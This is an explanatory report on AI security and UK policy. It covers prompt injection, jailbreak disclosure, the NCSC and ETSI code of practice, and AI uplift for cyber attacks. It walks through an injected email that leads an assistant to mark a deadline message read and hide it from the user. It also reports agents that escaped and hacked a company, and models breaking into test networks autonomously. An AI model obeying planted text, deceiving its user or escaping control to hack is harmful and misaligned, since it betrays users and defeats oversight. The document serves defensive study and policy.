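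An attacker doesn't always need the model's weights. They may be able to submit many photos and learn from which ones get through, or practise on a similar model. They want the system to make a wrong decision in their favour, such as a filter passing a banned image or a scanner passing a malicious file. Adversarial training helps, though it somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Limiting how many attempts one person can make also helps, as does adding a second, different check on important decisions.

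### Extracting private data

Private data can leak from a model's weights or from its prompt. An attacker may need only an ordinary user account to extract data from the weights. General knowledge of language does not help a model predict someone's phone number during training, so the weights may store the number if it appears often enough in the training data. An attacker who types the words that came before the number may then get the model to produce it.

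Developers can remove personal details and repeated documents before training. They can also use differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the weights and adds random noise to hide the remaining influence. The noise usually makes the model less accurate.

A prompt often contains more recent confidential information than the weights do, such as the customer records a company's chatbot uses to answer a question. The NCSC says prompt injection can reveal confidential information. Telling the chatbot to keep the records secret is a weak defence. A safer approach is to have ordinary software check who is asking and give the model only the records that person may see, because the model can't leak a record it never received.

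### Stealing the weights

A thief who wants the weights needs access to the computers that store or run the model, perhaps through a hacked account or a bribed employee. The thief only copies a file, so the original model keeps working as usual.

A stolen copy of an AI model saves the thief the money needed to train one. The developer also cannot stop the thief's use of the copy by suspending an account, watch for suspicious requests or withdraw the model. The thief can retrain the copy to answer requests that the original refuses. They can also search it for inputs that cause errors, with no limit on the number of attempts, and then use those inputs against the original.

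The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the field's top priority. A private company can defend itself against most criminals, but a foreign intelligence service has more time, money and people. The proposed remedies therefore include having governments share classified warnings with AI companies and help vet staff who work with sensitive models.

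The technical remedies make the file harder to reach or to use. Confidential computing, which the experts ranked fourth in importance, protects the weights while a model is running by processing them inside a sealed-off part of the hardware. A tamper-resistant module for storing weights, which ranked eighth, would add further protection. A simpler measure is to restrict how fast data can leave the building. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Copying it at one megabyte per second would take nearly 12 days, which gives the company time to notice. These measures don't protect models whose developers publish the weights, since anyone can download those.

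### Prompt injection: how an email takes over an assistant

To carry out a prompt injection, an attacker only needs to put text where an AI system will read it. If the system handles email, knowing the address is enough. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user asking an assistant whether any emails are urgent.

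The assistant consists of a language model and ordinary software around it. The software sends the model the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and a description of the available tools, such as those for opening the inbox and marking a message as read. The model responds with a request to open the inbox. The software opens it and adds the contents to the text it has already sent.

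One message in the inbox is a warning about a deadline on an important contract. Another looks like marketing but contains instructions for the assistant to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary.

The model now has to continue a text that contains the developer's instructions, the user's question and the attacker's passage. Training has made the model likely to follow instructions, and the passage looks like an instruction. If the attack works, the model requests the tool that marks a message as read, and the software carries out the request because it cannot detect that the attacker prompted it. The model then writes a friendly summary of the other emails, so the user sees nothing wrong and misses the deadline.

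Every part of the software has worked as its programmers intended, and the attacker has not guessed a password or broken into a server. The user could find the deception in the record of the assistant's actions, but these records are often long and technical, and few people will read one to check a summary that looks normal.

The damage an attack can do depends on the assistant's tools. An assistant that can send messages could pass on private files, and one that can make payments could lose money. Agents that browse the web are especially exposed. When explaining its defences, Anthropic points out that any page, advertisement or embedded document may carry hostile instructions, and that these agents can click, download and fill in forms.

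### Why the NCSC thinks it may never be fixed

Many security specialists see prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC article from December 2025, the centre's technical director for platforms research, David C, argues that this comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a complete fix exists.

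SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a badly designed website asks for your surname and pastes whatever you type into a command that looks up your record. If you type SQL instead of a surname, the database will run it, and you may be able to read or change everybody's records. The fix is a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the surname separately to fill the blank. The database never treats the contents of the blank as a command.

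A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. The developer may write "summarise the following email" and paste in the email, but the model receives both as tokens and predicts what comes next. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". He gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it may get an interview, because the system processes that sentence in the same way as the recruiter's instructions.

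Developers can train a model to prioritise some instructions, mark text that comes from outside, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C thinks the first two can make attacks harder but cannot create the separation that a database has. He is more sceptical about blocking known phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an attack. He advises buyers against trusting any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

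David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special powers for someone who lacks them, much as someone might use a forged letter to get a bank clerk to open a safe. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he argues that a language model will always be confusable. A developer should therefore assume that the trick will sometimes work and ask what the attacker could then do.

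The NCSC's main design advice is therefore to limit the system's powers with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. David C recommends a rule, proposed by the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to forward your files or delete your messages, because you would not let the stranger do so.

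In the example of the missed deadline, the rule would take away the tool for marking messages as read. The attacker could still keep the deadline out of the summary, but the email would stay unread in the inbox, where the user might notice it. The rule makes the assistant less useful, though, because many people want one that can act on the emails it reads.

David C also recommends keeping records of what the system does. Attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right, so a series of failed tool requests may be an early sign of an attack. He says that if an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, it may be better not to use a language model for the task.

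He worries about timing because of the history of SQL injection. Websites adopted databases long before most of them adopted the fix, and about a decade of data leaks followed. Companies are now adding language models to their products at a similar pace.

### How often do the attacks work?

David C is right that current models process instructions and data together, but this does not mean they must often confuse the two. People also read genuine and forged orders in the same way, and some become very good at telling them apart. How well models distinguish instructions from data has to be measured.

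The security company Gray Swan worked with AISI and several AI developers to design a large public competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe. Over about three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

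These rates do not directly predict what would happen to a real user. The participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and real attackers seldom have this information. But an attacker needs only one success, and even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition.

An attack that works on one model can also work on others. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks that worked on weak models seldom worked on strong ones. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better training is not enough and that developers also need to limit what agents can do. The NCSC takes a similar position.

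Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can keep trying. In a separate Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed over 99% of the time. The actual figure of 63% suggests that some targets are much harder to attack than others, but it is still far too high for an assistant that handles a company's payments. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared what three developers publish and found that only one showed how success grows with repeated attempts.

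Newer models resist attacks much better. In a Gray Swan test, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In Anthropic's own software, attacks on its web-browsing agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Claude Fable 5.1, a smaller update, also improved on Fable 5, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

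The Opus 5 results are the best evidence so far against the NCSC's pessimism, and they show that training and filters can achieve more than the comparison with databases might suggest. They do not show that the problem is solved, because a system that really failed 2% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of passing 129 independent tests, and attackers will invent methods that the tests did not include. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also said prompt injection may never be fully solved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even an earlier attack success rate of 1% as a meaningful risk.

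Training AI agents on more collected attacks can make them easier to hijack, according to research reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026). A large collection may consist mostly of thousands of slight variations on one attack, so a company that counts the attacks it has found may overestimate how much its model has learned.

Some developers now combine training with the kind of fixed limits that the NCSC favours. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft marks outside text so that its models can recognise it, and has developed a system, FIDES, that uses information flow control. This technique uses ordinary software to track where each piece of information came from and restrict what the agent may do with it. For example, an email assistant might be allowed to summarise a stranger's message but not to send a file that the message requests. The protection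 doesn't require the model to recognise the attack, but someone must label the sources correctly and choose sensible restrictions.

In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, one of them by planting false material in an agent's memory, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). By August, criminals were building their own tools for injecting instructions into agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Gray Swan has kept repeating its competition and has added a three-week contest with large prizes for breaking agents in the form companies deploy, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

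A well-behaved model can still do harm when an attacker writes part of its training data or prompt. The assistant that hid the contract deadline might have handled honest emails perfectly for a year before that. Its developer had not trained it to deceive anyone, and its user had asked a reasonable question.

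## What does the NCSC tell people who build and use AI to do?

The NCSC published its first principles for protecting machine learning systems in 2022, and its guidance has since become the basis of a European standard. Most of the guidance concerns the kinds of attack described above. The guidance is voluntary, and a company that follows all of it may still have a system that gives users bad advice.

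### From principles to a European standard

Kate, the NCSC technical director, told Powell that the *Principles for the Security of Machine Learning* were among the world's first guidance on securing AI. In *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, a speech she gave as the NCSC's chief executive, Cameron (2023) said she wanted AI developers to predict attacks and build in defences from the start, an approach known as "secure by design", instead of adding them years later or leaving users to carry the risk. She explained that the centre wanted to act early because people had paid little attention to security when the internet took off in the 1990s, expecting users to behave well, and attackers still exploit weaknesses from that time.

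In November 2023 the NCSC and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* jointly with 21 other agencies, which Claire W lists in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*. The 23 agencies come from 18 countries, including Chile, Japan and Nigeria. China is not among them, although it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of frontier AI, at a UK summit earlier that month.

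The guidelines cover four stages in the life of an AI system: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Claire W describes the main readers as companies whose products use a model that someone else hosts. Such a company usually can't inspect the model's weights or training data, so it has to concentrate on the software around the model.

The NCSC says in its slides *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* that it is neither a policy department nor a regulator. So the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which led on technology policy at the time, turned the guidelines into the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The department then took the Code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), an independent body with over 900 member organisations. It chose ETSI because industry has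 a large role there, the standards are free, and the process is usually fast.

ETSI published its version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported that at first glance it looked indistinguishable from the British code, though ETSI had not mentioned the UK's role. ETSI adopted the specification as a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. The definition of an end-user in the standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), still mentions what "the voluntary Code" expects of developers, a phrase left over from the British document.

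National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standard. Estonia's standards body, EVS, adopted it from 31 December 2025. The EVS catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation linked to the standard, so following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

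Two companion documents help organisations apply the standard. TR 104 128 gives examples of how to meet each requirement, and TS 104 216 explains how to check whether a system has met it. ETSI (2026) also announced TR 104 159, a report on generative AI that will cover deepfakes, misinformation and copyright as well as confidentiality. Deepfakes and misinformation are mostly problems of misuse, so ETSI's work on "securing AI" is expanding beyond protecting AI systems.

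The British government promised to update its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to match ETSI's text. As of May 2026, the Code's web page still showed no change since publication. The delay makes little practical difference because the two texts are nearly the same.

### What the Code requires, and of whom

The Code has 13 principles, and ETSI (2025) counts 72 points in its own version. Most of the principles apply to one or more of three roles. A *developer* creates or adapts an AI model or system. A *system operator* puts one to use in an organisation. A *data custodian* controls who may use the data and keeps it accurate. One organisation can have several roles, so a bank that builds its own fraud detector is both developer and operator. The Code does not cover people who build AI systems purely for academic research.

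In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The Code is voluntary, so an organisation has to meet the requirements only if it claims to follow the Code. Of the 72 points, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should".

The recommendations are concentrated in some parts of the Code. Four of the five points on human responsibility are only recommendations, including the one on designing systems so that people can oversee them. So are three of the four points on monitoring a system's behaviour. An organisation could therefore meet every requirement in the Code and skip seven of these nine points. They are among the parts of the Code closest to AI safety, because a person who reviews a system's output may notice a mistake that no attacker caused.

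### Support and uptake

The UK government consulted on a draft between May and August 2024 and received 123 responses. According to its *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), 80% of those who answered the main question supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and 11% opposed it. Support for each of the draft's 12 principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The government later added a thirteenth, on disposing of models and data.

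These figures come from people and organisations that chose to respond, many of them trade bodies, so they do not measure business opinion generally. Some of the 11% who opposed the plan did so because they wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory immediately.

Respondents were less satisfied with the amount of detail. Only 45% thought the draft contained enough detail to improve security, 32% thought it did not, and the rest did not know. The government's response wrongly describes the 45% as a majority. The government acted on the complaint by commissioning an implementation guide from a security architect at Kainos, an IT company.

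The response also states that, because of feedback, the government strengthened the provision on continuously reviewing a system's infrastructure from "should" to "shall". However, the published Code and the ETSI standard both still use "should".

There is little evidence on how many organisations follow the Code. The best available comes from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which researchers questioned businesses between August and December 2025. About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of those, 24% had any practices for managing its cyber security risks, which works out at about 7% of all businesses:

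0.31 × 0.24 ≈ 0.07.

A business with such practices may never have heard of the Code, so the share that follows it is probably lower than 24%. But the group also includes businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing to protect yet, so the 24% may understate the share of actual users that take precautions.

Only 1% of businesses named the NCSC, without prompting, as a source of cyber security advice. This understates the NCSC's reach. Recognition was much higher when interviewers mentioned particular government schemes, at 22% for a similar code on software security, and many businesses get their advice from consultants, who may pass on the NCSC's guidance without saying where it came from. It is more worrying that only 15% of businesses reviewed the cyber risks posed by their immediate suppliers, because most organisations get their AI from a supplier and the Code depends heavily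 on their asking that supplier questions.

### A hospital that follows every principle

A hospital might introduce an AI assistant in its emergency department. A nurse types in a patient's symptoms, the assistant suggests how soon a doctor should see the patient, and the nurse decides. A supplier made the assistant by training a general-purpose model further on old patient records. The supplier is the developer, the hospital is both the system operator and the custodian of its own records, and the nurse is an end-user.

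The patient doesn't fit any of the Code's categories. The Code defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by an AI system or its decisions, but a patient whose place in the queue depends on the assistant is directly affected. The definition is probably a drafting mistake, though ETSI's standard repeats it. The wording has little practical effect, because the only thing the Code recommends for affected entities is support after a cyber security incident.

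At the design stage (principles 1 to 4), the hospital trains its staff to recognise attacks on AI. The hospital and the supplier write down what the assistant is for and how someone might attack it, for example by planting false records in the training data. They give the assistant only the access it needs, so it can read the symptoms but cannot change a prescription. If the underlying model can also interpret images and the hospital needs only text, the supplier has to manage the risk from the unused ability. Nurses can overrule any suggestion, and the supplier designs the screen to show them the reasons for it.

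Development (principles 5 to 9) involves the most work. Both organisations keep a list of every model, dataset and connection, and control who can access them. The supplier keeps private training data in a separate environment. It records where and when it collected each piece of public training data, so that it can check whether it used a website later reported to be poisoned. It also publishes a *cryptographic hash* of each model file, a short value calculated from the file that others can recalculate to check whether the file has been altered. If the general-purpose model came with poor documentation, the hospital has to justify using it. Before the launch, independent specialists try to break in.

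When the assistant goes into use (principle 10), the hospital tells the nurses what happens to the data they enter, what the assistant's limitations are and how it may fail. After that (principles 11 and 12), the supplier provides security updates and tests any major update as if it were a new model. The hospital logs what the assistant and its users do, and checks the logs for odd behaviour. When it retires the assistant (principle 13), it securely deletes the data and settings.

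If the hospital and its supplier do all this, recommendations included, they can answer some questions about the assistant much better than others.

| Question | Does following the Code answer it? |
| --- | --- |
| Who can open the patient records? | Yes, the access controls determine this |
| Is this the model that the supplier released? | Yes, if its hash matches |
| What has changed since the launch, and who changed it? | Yes, from the logs and the record of changes |
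| Could an attacker manipulate it? | Partly, since no test covers every attack |
| Are its suggestions medically correct? | No |
| Is it equally good for all patients? | No |
| Do patients do better with it than without it? | No |

To see how a serious fault could survive all 13 principles, suppose the assistant has learned from the old records that a high temperature is the main sign of a dangerous infection. Older people with such infections often have no fever. Out of 1,000 patients who need a doctor at once, 800 are younger and 200 are older. The assistant correctly marks 95% of the younger patients as urgent but only 70% of the older ones:

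(0.95 × 800) + (0.70 × 200) = 760 + 140 = 900.

It has therefore recognised 90% of the urgent cases overall, which may be the hospital's target. But it has missed 30% of the urgent cases among older patients and 5% among younger ones, so an older patient is six times as likely to be missed.

The independent testers would not notice this, because they were looking for ways to attack the assistant. The logs would show nothing odd either. The Code recommends watching them for changes in behaviour, but the assistant has treated older patients this way since its first day. An experienced nurse might catch individual cases. To find the pattern, doctors and statisticians have to compare the assistant's suggestions with the patients' eventual diagnoses, separately for each age group.

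The security work would still be useful once somebody suspected a problem. The hospital could examine past cases in the logs, and the records of the training data might show that it included few older patients. The hospital could also be confident that the model already had the fault when it was bought and that nobody had tampered with it.

None of this is a criticism of the Code on its own terms, because the UK government said when it began its consultation that the work covered cyber security risks to AI and left safety to other parts of government. The government also changed "safety" to "security" in one provision to make the scope clearer. A hospital would misuse the Code if it presented compliance with it as proof that its assistant was safe for patients.

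### Can developers treat a broken safeguard like a software bug?

The Code requires developers and operators to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. A nurse's report of the problem with older patients might not qualify. CVE, the international catalogue of known software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and nobody is exploiting anything in the emergency department. The hospital would need a separate way to report harmful AI behaviour that involves no attack.

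Jailbreaks are closer to ordinary vulnerabilities, because someone deliberately defeats a protection. Kate of the NCSC and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at AISI, wrote about handling them in the same way in "From bugs to bypasses" (2025), the joint work mentioned earlier. According to Professional Security, they started from the NCSC's existing toolkit for vulnerability disclosure and drew on AISI's experience of testing safeguards and judging a Gray Swan competition for attacking AI agents. They discussed two kinds of scheme, one that only accepts reports of bypasses and one that also pays for them.

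Infosecurity Magazine reports that they expected such a scheme to keep outsiders testing safeguards after a model's release, give researchers practice, and get more of them into the habit of reporting problems responsibly. But sorting through the reports could take a lot of staff time, and they thought a developer needed good basic security before starting. The developer should also look for weaknesses itself first, so that it doesn't pay outsiders to find the obvious ones. The rules should make clear what counts as a success, and each report should have its own identifier and be easy to reproduce. They added that a scheme does not automatically make a model safer or more secure.

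Software companies can rely on disclosure partly because a typical bug has a definite location. A programmer finds the faulty line, corrects it and runs the attack again to confirm that it fails. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a machine learning model is shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, so its weaknesses are often harder to pinpoint, though they can be easy to exploit. If someone gets round a safeguard by asking for a dangerous recipe as a bedtime story, there is no faulty line to correct. The developer can train the model to refuse that story, but the same request may still work as a play.

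This makes it hard to count the flaws. If one researcher reports the story and another reports the play, the developer has to decide whether to pay for one discovery or two. It also complicates publication. With ordinary software, researchers commonly wait for a fix before publishing the details. But a fix that stops only the reported wording gives less protection once everybody can read how the attack worked.

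Kate and Kirk raised a related question about bypasses that work on several companies' models. Software makers have the same problem when their products share a component, but they can usually find out who uses it. Two AI models may share no code or weights and still be vulnerable to the same bypass. A researcher who tells only one developer may therefore leave the others exposed, but telling them all means trusting more people to keep the bypass secret.

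They also asked how to judge severity without knowing where a model is used. A bypass that makes a model ignore its standing instructions is a nuisance in a chatbot that recommends films, but in the hospital's assistant it could move someone to the wrong end of the queue. The developer of the underlying model may not know that the hospital uses it.

So the software model of disclosure is still useful, but it works better for receiving reports than for resolving them. In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue for public reporting channels and say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. Their claim is compatible with the difficulties above if "fix" means stopping a particular technique, which at least makes the next attacker work harder.

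### Research on open problems

The government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO conference on 25 November 2024, with £8.2 million from its Integrated Security Fund, according to LASR (2024). AISI's annual budget is about eight times as large. Plexal, an innovation company and one of the laboratory's partners, lists the others as GCHQ, the NCSC, AISI, the Foreign Office, the science and technology department, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast.

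LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* names three areas of work: AI supply chains, AI agents, and the computers and networks AI runs on. In March 2026 LASR invited applications for work on supply chains, and it arranges doctoral programmes with universities. LASR wants to turn research into products, and its output so far includes a group of start-ups working on supply chain security, according to Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups*. Their existence suggests there is a market, but a hospital would still need evidence that their products work.

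Supply chains are a reasonable priority because the Code asks organisations to check where their models and data came from and, as Kate told Powell, there is no global consensus on how to record, verify and share this information. The hospital's supplier might keep excellent records that the hospital cannot easily compare with another supplier's. But Kate also said that most recent "AI supply chain attacks" had been ordinary attacks on software, many of which developers could have prevented with familiar precautions. For most organisations, those precautions are probably a better use of money at present than a new product for tracing training data.

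In October 2026 the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book. Paul J and Brad A began their introduction to the chapter with how frontier AI is changing what cyber attackers and defenders can do. The NCSC's 2022 principles, by contrast, were about protecting machine learning systems themselves.

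## How much does AI help attackers?

Prompt injection and data poisoning are attacks on AI systems, but an attacker can also use an AI system to attack somebody else. Suppose a criminal wants to use ransomware to scramble a dental practice's patient records and demand money for restoring them. She asks a model to find a weakness in the practice's booking website and write code that exploits it, and the model does. This is misuse, because nobody attacked the model and it did what she asked. If it had refused, she might have needed a jailbreak or her own retrained copy of a model whose weights are public.

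The useful measure of AI's contribution is *uplift*, the difference between what an attacker can do with AI and what the same attacker could do without it. AI might let a skilled hacker break into a website in a day instead of a week, or let a novice do it who otherwise never could. Uplift is hard to measure because intelligence agencies watch real attackers but publish little of what they know, while researchers can test models precisely but only against imitation targets.

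### How the NCSC makes its forecasts

The NCSC published assessments of AI's effect on hacking in January 2024, May 2025 and autumn 2026. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the second of these, says the NCSC's analysts combine classified intelligence with public sources, academic work and industry knowledge. Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, said the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment. Readers can't see the secret evidence, so they have to judge the analysts largely by their track record.

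The analysts express likelihood in fixed terms from the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for British intelligence analysts.

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Remote chance | 5% or less |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

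Some of these terms are easy to misread. A "realistic possibility" is slightly less likely than not. Events called "unlikely" should happen about three times in ten, so one happening does not show that the analysts were wrong. If none of them happened, the analysts would be overstating the probability.

### Three forecasts and how they fared

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the NCSC judged it almost certain that AI would increase the number and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It expected AI to help attackers most with *social engineering*, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. A model can write a convincing email without the spelling mistakes that used to give scams away.

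The analysts also rated the likely uplift for different attackers. Novices would gain a lot at social engineering, from a low base. Organised criminals would gain very little at writing malicious software. No group would gain much at moving through a network after breaking in. The analysts thought such work would still need human experts, and that a model could only write malware that evades detection if it had good examples of working attacks to learn from. They considered it a realistic possibility that some states had enough of these examples. They thought more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025. The assessment assumed no major breakthrough in AI and did not cover attacks on AI systems themselves.

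By May 2025 the NCSC's emphasis had moved from tricking people to finding flaws in software, which it judged highly likely to be AI's most important contribution to hacking. When a software company releases a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed it. The time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten it further. But it thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027, because skilled people would still be needed. It expected that only the most capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in the near term.

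The NCSC's latest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, and its annual review, published on 3 November 2026, both look ahead to 2028. The NCSC considers it highly likely that by 2028 somebody will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure, such as its power or water supply, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). The NCSC also considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations by then, according to Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026). The review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), adds that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

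The ransomware forecast is more specific than anything in the 2024 assessment, so it is easier to check if investigators can tell whether AI powered the malware. The forecast of "more attacks with more impact" is much harder to check, because attacks increase for many reasons and the analysts gave no figure for AI's share. The annual review's count of 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026 covers attacks of every kind.

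The analysts correctly predicted in 2024 that AI would mostly improve existing methods. In the year to August 2026, most successful attacks still relied on stolen passwords, social engineering and known flaws in systems connected to the internet. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a genuine account. In November Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned that there could be an unprecedented rise in incidents. According to The Straits Times, he said the cause would be old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale, not new kinds of attack invented by AI.

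The 2025 forecast about automation looks much weaker. The analysts called automation unlikely because they thought skilled people would have to stay involved, but by December 2026 two models had broken into a well-protected test network without human help. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents also hacked a real company, Hugging Face, with no human attacker directing them. The network break-ins were only tests, the forecast period has not ended, and "unlikely" allowed for a chance of about three in ten. The assessment also warned that technical surprise was likely.

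### How long a task can a model finish?

AISI tests AI models' hacking skills directly. One of its measures is the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks a model can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method.

The tests are self-contained hacking problems, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. AISI measures a problem's length by the time a human expert would need to solve it. It timed experts on over a third of the problems and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all of them and works out the problem length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time than that.

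AISI then fits a curve to the results of the best models over time. If a horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months

time horizon = starting horizon × 2^(*t*/*d*).

In November 2025 AISI estimated that *d* was 8 months. In February 2026 it put the figure at 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when companies began to release models that work through a problem at length before answering. This difference matters a great deal over a couple of years. Starting from 16 minutes, a doubling time of 8 months gives a horizon of just over two hours after two years:

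16 × 2^(24/8) = 128 minutes.

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it is over nine hours:

16 × 2^(24/4.7) ≈ 551 minutes.

Two models released after February, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted. AISI said at the time that it could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that by late November AISI had told the prime minister in a letter that the strongest models since February had been improving even faster.

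The estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Results from METR, a non-profit research group that measures time horizons on software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. This is good supporting evidence, but both groups use human working time to measure difficulty, so they would share any error that it causes. Such errors are possible because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

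The horizons are much less certain than the trend. Only six of AISI's problems would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests cannot show how much longer a problem it could solve. AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens of text per problem, which keeps the results comparable but understates what a model can do with more tokens. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them.

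### Breaking into a simulated company

A real attacker has to solve many different problems in sequence. AISI therefore also tests models in *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. In a range called "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a small company's network and must complete 32 steps to finish the attack.

A long attack is hard because one failure can end it. If a model succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time and could never retry, its chance of completing all 32 would be

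0.963^32 ≈ 0.30.

If it succeeded at each step 98.4% of the time, its chance of completing the attack would be about 0.60, so a gain of two percentage points per step would double the rate of successful attacks. Real models can retry a failed step, so these figures are not estimates of their actual reliability, but the calculation helps explain why results on ranges can improve so suddenly.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to solve a second range, "Cooling Tower". Both ranges were undefended, and AISI had built in a weak route for models to find.

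AISI spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the American security company SpecterOps. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its design. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its office, management and research computers in three separately administered groups. The fictional company encrypts or signs its internal traffic, reserves a special computer for administrators, and runs software that looks for malicious activity on its machines. AISI planted no weak route this time, and the NCSC helped review the security design.

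Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no network account. It had to take control of the research computers by obtaining a value calculated from the administrator's password, which an attacker can use in place of the password. AISI gave it this goal and no other help.

| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
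| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to establish that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at The Last Ones. The Zero Energy results are much clearer. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

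GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Henry de Zoete of AISI wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

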